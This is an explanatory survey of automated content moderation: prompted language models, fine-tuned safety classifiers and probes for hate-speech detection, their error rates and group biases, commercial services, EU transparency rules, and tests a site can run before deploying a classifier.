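A website can use a large language model in place of a fine-tuned BERT in three ways. It can prompt the model with a written policy and each comment, and ask whether the comment breaks the policy. It can run a safety classifier such as Llama Guard, a large model that its developer has fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful text. Or it can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the large model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

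Prompting a large language model requires no labelled training set for the task, so it avoids the skew in such sets that led earlier classifiers to treat "football" or "gay" as a sign of abuse. Safety classifiers and probes still learn from labelled examples, although they start from a far more capable language model. With any of these methods, the text alone won't show who wrote it, and most flagged posts may still be harmless when harmful posts are rare.

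### Prompted models up to 2023

Early large language models were poor at detecting toxic comments. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) collected the answers of 56 models from HELM, a public archive of language model tests run at Stanford. The models, which date from about 2019 to 2023, had to say whether each of 2,000 comments from CivilComments was toxic. Half the comments mentioned Black people and half mentioned White people.

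Accuracy ranged from 29.5% to 72.2%. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, a program that always answered "not toxic" would have scored 70.6%. Only six models beat that score, four equalled it, and 46 did worse.

Kher and colleagues also compared how often each model called comments about the two groups toxic:

$$\text{gap} = \left| P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{Black}) - P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{White}) \right|$$

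The gap ranged from 0 to 76.1 percentage points, and model size didn't predict it well. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a gap of 1.3 points and 51.4% accuracy, while the seven-billion-parameter version had a gap of 23.1 points and 72.0% accuracy.

A gap of zero is not necessarily a good result. The four models that scored exactly 70.6% all had a gap of zero, presumably because they answered "not toxic" every time. If these comments resemble the full CivilComments test set, a perfect classifier would have a gap of about three points, because a slightly higher share of the comments about Black people is toxic. That difference is too small to justify a gap of 76 points. The gap also doesn't show which group a model flagged more often.

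### Prompted models since 2024

A prompted model can give a probability as well as an answer. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave each model two options, A for "flag" and B for "do not flag", and used the softmax function to turn the model's raw scores for the two letters into a probability.

The test has about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, and roughly half of the items are harmful. ToxiGen is one of the seven, but others contain requests to chatbots or descriptions of immoral acts, so the averages cover much more than hateful posts. The table gives error rates in percent for six open models from 2023 and 2024, followed by two newer models from OpenAI.

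| Prompted model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 26.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7 | 24.9 |

Given the same instruction, one model flagged most harmless items and another missed more than half of the harmful ones. Prompting therefore removes the skew of a training set, but how strictly a site moderates still depends on the model it uses. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless remark someone made about themselves, while OLMo-2-7B did not flag a statement that excluded a group without using a slur.

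Even at GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, only about one in 18 flags would be correct on a site where 0.7% of posts were harmful. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some of the harmless test items came from a dataset designed to provoke false alarms.

The open models were also overconfident, but Hu corrected much of this with temperature scaling, which had not helped Surana's toxicity classifiers. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error to about a sixth to a third of its original size.

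The four 2026 models that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck made far fewer mistakes, with balanced accuracy of over 95%. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of this difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences that appear in identical form for all seven groups, GLM's false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other six groups.

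### What a written policy can change

A fine-tuned classifier keeps the definition its raters used until someone relabels the data and trains it again. With a prompted model, a site can change the definition by editing a paragraph of policy in the prompt. *Out-of-date labels* are then no longer a problem, but the wording of the policy matters more.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested this on posts from the social network Bluesky, using models that read both text and images. When the policy consisted only of short label descriptions, the models flagged too many posts. Detailed rules with reasons reduced this and brought the models' judgments closer to those of human raters.

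A more detailed policy doesn't help if it leaves something out. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to their prompt. The definition lists national and ethnic origin as protected characteristics, but not immigration status. Hy4 Preview then missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, and the explanation it generated was that immigrants were not on the list. Its miss rate for hateful sentences about immigrants had been 2.9 percentage points higher than for the same sentences about other groups. With the definition added, the gap was 6.7 points.

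The definition lists sex, but it helped much less with hate about women. Hy4's excess of missed hate about women was still 6.7 points and DeepSeek Flash's was 2.6, and neither improvement was statistically significant. DeepSeek still classified a threat to murder "that woman" as anger at one person, although it classified the same threat as hate speech for all six other groups. A written policy evidently doesn't override everything a model has already learned.

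### Sentiment, and what each option costs

Small fine-tuned models are still competitive with large language models on ordinary reviews. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several datasets, including the film reviews in IMDb and SST-2. Across all tests, the fine-tuned models had similar and often better F1 scores, with a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and response time.

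That comparison favours the fine-tuned models, because each had trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset as its test. In BOSS, even the much older gpt-3.5-turbo beat fine-tuned T5 on all three sentiment tests from new sources. More recently, Wang and Song tested four models on IMDb reviews, using both the originals and the versions that Kaushik and colleagues had paid people to write by editing them. The models' balanced accuracy was between 91.7% and 94.8%. BERT had averaged about 91% over original and edited reviews after training on 19,000 originals, and about 94% after training on edited reviews as well. The test sets overlap only partly, but prompted models seem to do about as well on these reviews as a BERT model trained for them.

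Fine-tuning a small model usually costs far less than collecting the labels for it. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) fine-tuned 54 small models for $16.59 in total, or about 31 cents each.

Prompting a large model costs money for every text. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, budgeted $15 for OpenAI's models, which labelled 16,524 texts and wrote some of them. That is less than a tenth of a cent per text. At the same rate, labelling the roughly 51 million English tweets posted each day in 2022 would cost up to $46,000 a day. A small forum could easily afford this rate, while a large platform would have reason to send only its difficult posts to the large model.

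Large models also improve little on simpler methods when the abuse is explicit and the test data resembles the training data. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports 93.2% accuracy on posts from the white nationalist forum Stormfront for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the best model in the comparison, and 89.7% for a method based on word frequencies.

### Hate speech written by machines

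Large models also create a new kind of shift, because they can write hateful text. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for hateful, neutral and positive texts about 34 identity groups. Three of the researchers labelled 3,641 of the texts as hateful and 4,197 as harmless. The team then tested eight detectors on them, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models.

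Most detectors performed fairly well overall. The best was TweetHate, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets, with an F1 of 86.4. But Perspective's F1 was 87.8 on text from GPT-3.5 and only 62.1 on text from GPT-4. F1 depends partly on the share of texts that are hateful, which was 72% for GPT-3.5 and 31% for GPT-4. Perspective's false positive rate, which doesn't depend on that share, rose from 18.5% to 53.7%.

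Swearing seems to be one cause. Of the harmless texts by GPT-4, 53% contained profanity, often as emphasis in a compliment, compared with 17% of those by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also used a wider vocabulary and less predictable phrasing.

Becker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 and found the same pattern. They also found that machine-written hate is not especially hard to detect. On comments written by people, Perspective's F1 was 48.4 and TweetHate's was 66.3, well below their results on most of the machine-written text. By then GPT-4 no longer wrote anything hateful when given the same requests, and neither did the newer GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote more hate than any other model in the study.

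In the replication, Becker and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to label texts. On the original HateBench texts, its F1 was 86.5, almost the same as TweetHate's. It caught more of the hateful texts (91.8% against 80.8%), but a smaller share of the texts it flagged were actually hateful (81.7% against 89.2%). It labeled 748 of the 4,197 harmless texts hateful, a false positive rate of about 18%. Its F1 was 75.4 for texts about Asian people, 76.1 for texts about Black people and 95.9 for texts about Christians. The share of hateful texts differs between groups, which may explain part of that spread.

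Harmless mentions of gay people were again a problem for the older detectors, all but one of which wrongly flagged many, including "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The study generated at most 486 texts per group, so these counts must include other text, perhaps the human comments.

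The problem did not appear with the thresholds from the original study. Becker and colleagues had chosen their own thresholds to maximize F1 across all groups combined, and a threshold that works well on average can still be lower than the scores of harmless sentences containing "gay".

### Large models fine-tuned as safety classifiers

Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and WildGuard is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). When Hu prompted Llama-3.1-8B and a close relative of Mistral-7B, both flagged far too much. Fine-tuning can correct this, because the labelled examples show the model how strict to be. In Hu's comparison, four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, raised fewer false alarms than the general models and had better-calibrated scores.

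Several of these classifiers also missed harm more often when it was of a kind their documentation didn't cover, just as classifiers do worse on text from new sources. Developers build them mainly to check conversations with chatbots. WildGuard, for example, looks for malicious requests, harmful answers and refusals. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes the newer Llama Guard 4 as a classifier of text and images whose labels follow a standard list of hazards. A tweet that insults immigrants differs from a request for dangerous instructions in both its wording and the rule it breaks.

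*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing systems separate abusive tweets from ordinary requests to a chatbot. The systems included Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, and the Perspective and OpenAI services. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the abusive tweets, the best existing system flagged 75.2% of the harmless requests in one test and 61.7% in another, which used tweets from HSOL. Many abusive tweets must therefore have received scores as low as those of harmless requests.

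Ganguly and colleagues' own detector, which learns only what safe requests look like, had low false positive rates of 2.0% and 3.5%. But the harmless texts in this test were all chatbot requests, so a detector could do well by flagging every tweet. The result doesn't show whether it can tell an abusive tweet from a friendly one, which is what a social media site needs.

Fine-tuning a large model doesn't stop it from relying on individual words either. In Chance and Chang's test of reclaimed slurs, Llama Guard 3 flagged posts containing the n-word or a common anti-gay slur at the highest rates, even when the writer used the word in a friendly way.

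### Probes on a model's internal numbers

Training a probe can't distort the pretrained features, because it leaves the large model unchanged. A probe also adds little computation if the site already uses the model for something else. But a probe can learn any skew in its training examples, as Klein's experiment with comments about Muslims and LGBTQ people showed for Qwen2.5-7B.

Gemma-2-9B, the other model in the experiment, gave the same result. When 90% of the toxic training comments and 10% of the harmless ones mentioned these groups, its best probes usually rated harmless comments about them as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither, with a BPSN AUC of 0.29 to 0.43. When toxic and harmless training comments mentioned the groups equally often, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.83–0.84. The ordinary AUC, measured on comments with the same mix as the training data, fell from 0.94 to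 0.84 because mentions of the groups no longer helped predict the label.

In Klein's swap test, changing the named group moved the scores of the best probes trained on skewed data by 24% to 45% of the distance between the two classes for Qwen, and by 30% to 50% for Gemma. When the training data was balanced, the net movement was at most 8%.

If balanced data isn't available, developers can try to erase the group from the internal numbers before training the probe. As in SCER, the difference between the averages for comments with the same label that do and don't mention the group gives a direction *u*, here scaled to length one. Developers then remove that direction from every comment's numbers *z*:

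$$z' = z - (u \cdot z)\, u$$

Klein did this for toxic comments as well as harmless ones. In one comparison, the effect of a swap fell from 40% to 28% for Qwen and from 26% to 18% for Gemma. The ordinary AUC also fell, by 0.05 for Qwen and 0.04 for Gemma. Erasing a direction removes only what differs on average, so the probe could still recognise the group in other ways.

Changing how the probe is chosen helped more. Developers normally keep the probe with the highest ordinary AUC on development data. When Klein instead chose by BPSN AUC and included probes with erased directions among the candidates, the effect of a swap fell from 43% to 15% for Qwen and from 31% to 11% for Gemma. The ordinary AUC fell by less than 0.04 in both cases. This method requires labels for which comments mention the group, but no edited comments.

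### Have the models already seen the tests?

HateCheck, ToxiGen, CivilComments and the edited film reviews have been public for years, so a model may have read them during pretraining, perhaps with their labels. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and has a true accuracy of *a* on the rest, its score is

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,a$$

If a model that scored 96% had memorised half the answers, its accuracy on the other half would be 92%. The 2026 models would have to have memorised about 87% of the HateCheck answers for their accuracy on the rest to be as low as Perspective's 69% in 2020.

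The models' mistakes make it unlikely that they were reproducing memorized HateCheck labels, since that would have given the right answers. All four of Wang and Song's models were wrong on the same 26 sentences, about ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, the models flagged abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels as not hateful. The models seem to apply a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's.

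The film reviews support the same conclusion. DeepSeek Flash classified 95.5% of the original reviews correctly and 92.0% of the edited ones. Across the four models, accuracy was 78% to 90% on reviews that people had edited to be positive and 94% to 98% on all the others, including those edited to be negative. This counts against memorisation of the originals as the explanation, since that should lower accuracy on edits in both directions. The models' explanations often cited criticism or sarcasm that the editors had left in, so some of the labels may be doubtful.

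Newly written text gives a more direct check for memorisation. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels on 86.4% of the published HateBench texts. Becker and colleagues labelled 900 of their new texts by hand, and GPT-5-mini agreed with those labels on 87.6%. Some of the new texts were easier, since GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on the 200 from GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b. Agreement on the other 700 was 84%, about two points lower than on the published texts. This small drop suggests that memorisation contributed little to the published score, at least for this model and this kind of text.

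## What the failures mean for content moderation

Many websites rent a classifier instead of training one. They send each comment to a company's service, get back a score and use it to decide what to do with the comment. They usually can't see the model or its training data, so the only way to find its weaknesses is to send it text and look at the scores.

### Five commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The dates matter because Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not document the versions of their models.

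The first test measured error rates on the ToxiGen, CivilComments, HateXplain and SBIC datasets. SBIC contains social media posts that often imply a stereotype without stating it. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts flagged and the second is the percentage of harmful texts missed.

| Service | ToxiGen | CivilComments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
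| Amazon Comprehend | 7 / 52 | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 |
| Google text moderation | 39 / 36 | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16 / 64 | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 |
| OpenAI moderation | 6 / 33 | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 |
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 |

The 33% miss rate for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the sentences were toxic, so the published accuracy of 70.3% would mean that the service missed about 54% of the toxic ones.

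Perspective missed 75% of ToxiGen's toxic sentences and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored toxic sentences higher than harmless ones, but most toxic sentences still scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them. On CivilComments, which Jigsaw released, the AUC was 0.97, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 in Jigsaw's documentation. A customer who read only that documentation would have had little reason to expect the ToxiGen result.

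Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. When the researchers mixed sentences about Jewish people with a random selection of others, the service's AUC was 0.49, about chance level, so a different threshold would hardly have helped. Google's documentation told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

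The second test swapped words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, in 25,738 pairs of sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. Scores were usually higher when a sentence named a marginalised group. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people, and it appeared in all five services. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for LGBTQ terms in general. Scores from OpenAI's service changed least. Sentences about Latino people often scored lower than the same sentences about white people, perhaps because the training data contained little abuse of Latino people.

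The third test applied SHAP to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. SHAP hides words in a text and estimates how much each one contributed to the score. "Gay" and "Muslim" were among the words that most often pushed harmless texts over OpenAI's threshold, while "lucky" and "health" helped keep hateful ones below it.

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but 6% of Perspective's. The researchers disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They considered 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives hateful, depending on the service, and 7% to 12% of the supposed false negatives harmless. The true error rates are therefore probably a little lower than those in the table.

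### The rise and closure of Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal posts. The service was free and responded in about a tenth of a second. *The New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues recount this history in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, their review of 241 papers that used or studied the service.

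Jigsaw normalised Perspective's toxicity scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, a comment that scored 0.80 would have about a 4% chance of being toxic, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated on Jigsaw's dataset. Many users treated the score itself as that chance.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change or letting customers stay on an older version. Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and coded insults change, but the same threshold could suddenly flag a different share of comments. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic and 232 newly did, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on HELM's toxicity test.

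Perspective's errors also affected language models. In 29 of the 241 papers, researchers used it to filter training text for language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate models. The filtering removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and of harmless writing about LGBTQ people. Researchers who then evaluated the finished model with Perspective couldn't tell from the scores what the filter had removed. A model that produced veiled insults could also score well, because Perspective tended not to flag them.

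The service closes on December 31, 2026. Perspective API's closure notice gives two reasons: demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw isn't helping customers move to another service. The main alternatives each have drawbacks:

- Detoxify is a family of open models that includes the toxic-bert classifier Ghimire tested on African American English. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it has a similar idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer meant.
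- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories. Customers call it by a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name, as Jigsaw did.
- Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open models that a site can run itself. The site writes the definition of harm into the prompt, and it can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

Whichever model they choose, sites can't keep their old thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. A site that still has access to Perspective can score a few thousand of its past comments with both Perspective and the new model before the end of December. It can then at least choose a threshold that flags the same share of comments as before. For comparisons on public data, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts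 from 77 datasets.

### Who bears the errors

A false positive harms a post's author and would-be readers, while a false negative harms the people a post attacks. Both errors often harm members of the same group. In the 2025 audit, the services flagged harmless posts about LGBTQ people and missed veiled hate against them.

Small differences in the false positive rate can have large effects on individuals, because people post repeatedly and many sites suspend users after several violations. Suppose a site suspends anyone who has three posts removed, and someone writes 100 harmless comments. If the classifier wrongly removes 1% of such comments, each independently, the chance of suspension is about 8%. At 5%, it is about 88%. Someone who often writes about being gay or Muslim could easily face the higher rate on a site where other users face the lower one.

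Some of the harm never appears in a platform's records. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on disabled people whose posts about disability were wrongly restricted. Some began to censor themselves, and some used the platforms less. People who face abuse that a platform doesn't act on may also leave, so fewer remain to report it.

### Deleting, hiding, warning or asking a person

How accurate a classifier needs to be depends on what the site does with its scores. Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful. If acting on a harmful post prevents an amount of harm *B*, and acting on a harmless one causes an amount *C*, the action does more good than harm when

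$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Human review differs slightly because it takes the same amount of the moderator's time whether or not the post is harmful. If that time costs *c* and the moderator always decides correctly, review is worthwhile when *p* is above *c*/*B*. The values in this table are invented, on a scale where an unmoderated harmful post does 10 units of harm.

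| Action | Harm prevented if the post is harmful | Cost if it is harmless | Worthwhile when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete automatically | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Show to fewer people | 6 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Ask the writer to reconsider | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Send to a moderator | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With these values, sending a post to a moderator is better than deleting it automatically until *p* reaches nearly 99%. Automatic deletion makes sense mainly when a site has too few moderators, or when a post could do serious damage before a moderator reads it.

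The probability *p* has to be the real chance that a post on that site is harmful, which may be far from the classifier's score. It also has to hold for posts just above the threshold. Even if 90% of all deleted posts are harmful, the figure for those just above the threshold may be 60%, and the site would do better to send those to a moderator.

Reducing a post's visibility is milder than deleting it, but the writer may not notice and so never complain. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) suggests that Facebook also makes these decisions with less certainty. In the first half of 2025, Facebook reduced the visibility of 48,115 posts in the EU for hateful conduct, all but 26 automatically. Writers contested 9,516 such decisions, and Facebook reversed 46% of those. It removed 923,388 posts for hateful conduct, about half automatically, and reversed 12% of the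 197,216 removals that people contested. The comparison is rough because Facebook can reduce a post's visibility even if the post breaks no rule, and some complaints concerned earlier decisions.

Mistakes are more acceptable when a classifier triggers a warning than when it deletes a comment. A warning like the one in Coral's early comment software leaves the writer in control and delays someone who wrote a harmless comment by only a few seconds. But mistakes that repeatedly affect the same people are not acceptable even in warnings. A gay man who got a warning every time he mentioned his husband would reasonably find it insulting.

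### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 17, 2024. Article 15 requires online services to publish a yearly report on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Small companies are exempt unless their platform counts as "very large". Very large platforms must report every six months and give the accuracy figures for each official EU language.

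Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that the term "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act is too vague. The Act doesn't specify which posts to test or who decides the correct answer, and the percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of performance when harmful posts are rare.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the duty more specific for data from July 1, 2025 onwards. Companies must report accuracy, precision and recall (the share of harmful posts caught) separately for each type of moderation system, and describe how they calculated these figures. "Where possible", they should also describe how the figures vary between groups, such as demographic categories.

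Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the Digital Services Act mostly requires counts of removals and appeals, which can't show whether the decisions were right. Davy also writes that the Commission's rules did not address how to define the measures. This criticism is a little harsh, since the rules require precision and recall by name, but companies still choose their own samples and judges. The rules also, confusingly, require recall "for automatically removed content". Nobody can calculate recall from removed posts alone, because the harmful posts that a system missed are still on the site.

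The Act doesn't require a person to make the first decision. Under Article 17, a platform must give the writer its reasons and say whether it used automated tools. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, including about reduced visibility, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which still leaves room for a good deal of automation. In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from people whose content or accounts it had restricted on Facebook and Instagram.

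The largest platforms must also pay for independent audits under Article 37. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify platforms' claims about their moderation. But the duties fall on platforms. According to the 2025 audit, Jigsaw was not subject to the data-access rules that apply to Google, so a newspaper's comment section can depend on a classifier that no regulator has examined.

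### What platforms disclose

Meta's main indicator in the Facebook report is the automation overturn rate, the share of automatic actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. The rate in every language was higher than the overall 4.1%, probably because that figure also includes other actions, such as automatically closing fake accounts.

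An overturn rate can't stand in for an error rate, as Meta acknowledges. If *e* is the share of actions that were wrong, *a* the share of wrong actions that people contest, and *r* the share of those that the platform corrects, then

$$\text{overturn rate} = e \cdot a \cdot r$$

Suppose that 10% of a platform's removals of one group's posts are mistakes, compared with 20% for another group, and that the platform corrects 80% of the mistakes that people contest. If the first group contests half of its wrongful removals and the second contests a fifth, the platform overturns 4.0% of the first group's removals and 3.2% of the second's, leaving out correct removals that it reverses by mistake. The second group's lower overturn rate makes it appear better treated, even though twice as large a share of its removals were mistakes.

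Meta has since begun to publish a better measure, enforcement precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% and 92% for the end of the first half of 2026, which means that roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was still a mistake.

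These are worldwide averages over every kind of violation, including spam and nudity. Hateful conduct made up 3.9% of the posts Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. If the worldwide mix is similar, precision on hateful conduct could fall from 90% to 50% and lower the average by only about 1.6 points.

TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. If the accuracy figure is the share of removals that were correct, about 220,000 removals were wrong. If it is the share of all decisions that were correct, we can learn very little from it, for the reason Wei and colleagues gave.

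The newer reports, in the Commission's format, are easier to compare. Maynard has combined those of 33 services for the second half of 2025 into a dashboard that shows accuracy, precision and recall by service and language. Readers could use it to spot a classifier that works badly in Maltese, but not one that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless German posts about Muslims, because it doesn't break down errors by the group a post is about. The Facebook report doesn't either.

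Platforms could publish false positive rates for posts that mention different groups without asking users about their religion or sexual orientation. The group that a post mentions is usually visible in the text, so moderators can label a random sample of posts that mention Muslims, for example, and count the false positives. Measuring errors by the writer's own group, as platforms would need to do for dialect, is harder and raises privacy problems.

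Complaints lead platforms to correct many mistakes. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* (2026) reports that platforms overturned nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act. Calculating how often platforms are wrong would also require the total number of decisions.

### Automation and automatic removal

No company could employ enough people to read everything its users post. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items in three months, and even on Twitter, moderators guided by a classifier would have had to read millions of tweets a day to find most of the hate. Classifiers can also score a comment before it appears, whereas Facebook's median time to act on a notice of illegal content was 9.2 hours. In that time, the target and many other people may see the post.

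Automation also spares people distressing work. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of severe mental health problems among moderators who work for outside contractors, some for as little as $1.80 an hour. This is a strong reason to automate the removal of violent videos and images of child abuse, but a weaker one for automating the removal of borderline comments about immigration or gay marriage, which are much less disturbing to read.

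Platforms are already reducing human review. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The number of moderators covering the region had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), Meta has replaced about half of its human moderation and aims to exceed 90% by late 2026.

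One argument against automatic removal is that a classifier repeats its mistakes. Human moderators are biased too, but they make different mistakes, so a post that one misreads may get a fairer reading from another. A classifier that overestimates the toxicity of "I am a gay man" does so every time, on every site that uses it. Software faults spread just as widely. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

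Jigsaw itself advised against full automation. But having a person approve each removal helps only if that person judges the post independently. The 2025 audit warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation. A moderator who has 30 seconds per post and sees a score of 0.95 on the screen may just accept the score.

The volume of posts justifies sorting all of them automatically, but it justifies automatic removal only where the classifier is reliable. According to Facebook, automated tools made 99% of its spam removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, but only 49% of those for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for threats and incitement. Better models should allow more automation. The 2026 models that Wang and Song tested handle negation and quotation well, so automatic decisions on such posts are easier to defend than they were in 2020. Reclaimed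 slurs are still poorly suited to automatic decisions, because the text alone often doesn't show whether they are abusive.

### Tests to run before use

A site should first write down its own rule and label its own posts by it, because a classifier's results on someone else's dataset also depend on how that dataset defines toxicity. Moderators should label the posts without seeing the classifier's scores, which could influence their judgment.

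Labelling a purely random sample is inefficient when harmful posts are rare. It is better to sort a month's posts by score, draw a random sample from each range and scale up the results. This invented example has 100,000 posts.

| Score | Posts | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 1,000 | 400 | 240 | 600 |
| 0.3 to below 0.8 | 4,000 | 400 | 30 | 300 |
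| Below 0.3 | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 95 |

With the threshold at 0.8, precision is 60%, and the classifier catches about 600 of 995 harmful posts, or 60%. A random sample of 1,800 posts would have contained only about 18 harmful ones. The estimate of missed posts is still uncertain, because it depends heavily on the single harmful post in the last row. Chance in that row alone could put the share of harmful posts caught between about 42% and 67%. On these figures, the site could send posts scoring 0.8 or higher to moderators but should not delete them automatically.

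The next step is to measure false positives for each group that people on the site discuss. Moderators can search for posts that mention the group, whatever score the classifier gave them, and label randomly chosen results until they have about 200 harmless posts. If the classifier flags 10% of these, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The search terms should include the words that members of the group use for themselves. If some users write in a particular dialect, moderators need a separate sample of their posts, labelled by people who know the dialect. They also need a sample of abusive posts about each group, because a classifier can have few false positives and still miss most of the abuse.

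Some important kinds of text will be too rare in a month's posts to test the classifier on. For these, the site can write short test sentences in the style of HateCheck, using its own subjects and slang. Examples include a quoted insult that the user objects to, a friendly use of a reclaimed slur, and a threat without a swear word. With little extra work, the site can also swap the group's name in harmless sentences. If the classifier passes 100 out of 100 such sentences, its true error rate on similar sentences could still be as high as 3%.

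The classifier should then run for a few weeks on live posts without acting on them. When Meta tests new tools this way, the software records what it would have done, and reviewers check those decisions against current posts. The trial also shows how many posts would reach moderators each day and whether the moderators would have time to read them properly. The site should choose its thresholds only after this trial, with a separate one for each action.

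Finally, the site should save a few hundred of the labelled posts with their scores and the date, and run them through the classifier again every week. If the site runs a fixed version of the model itself, the scores should stay the same. If it uses a company's service and the scores change, the company has probably changed the model, and the site needs to check its thresholds again before letting the classifier remove anything.
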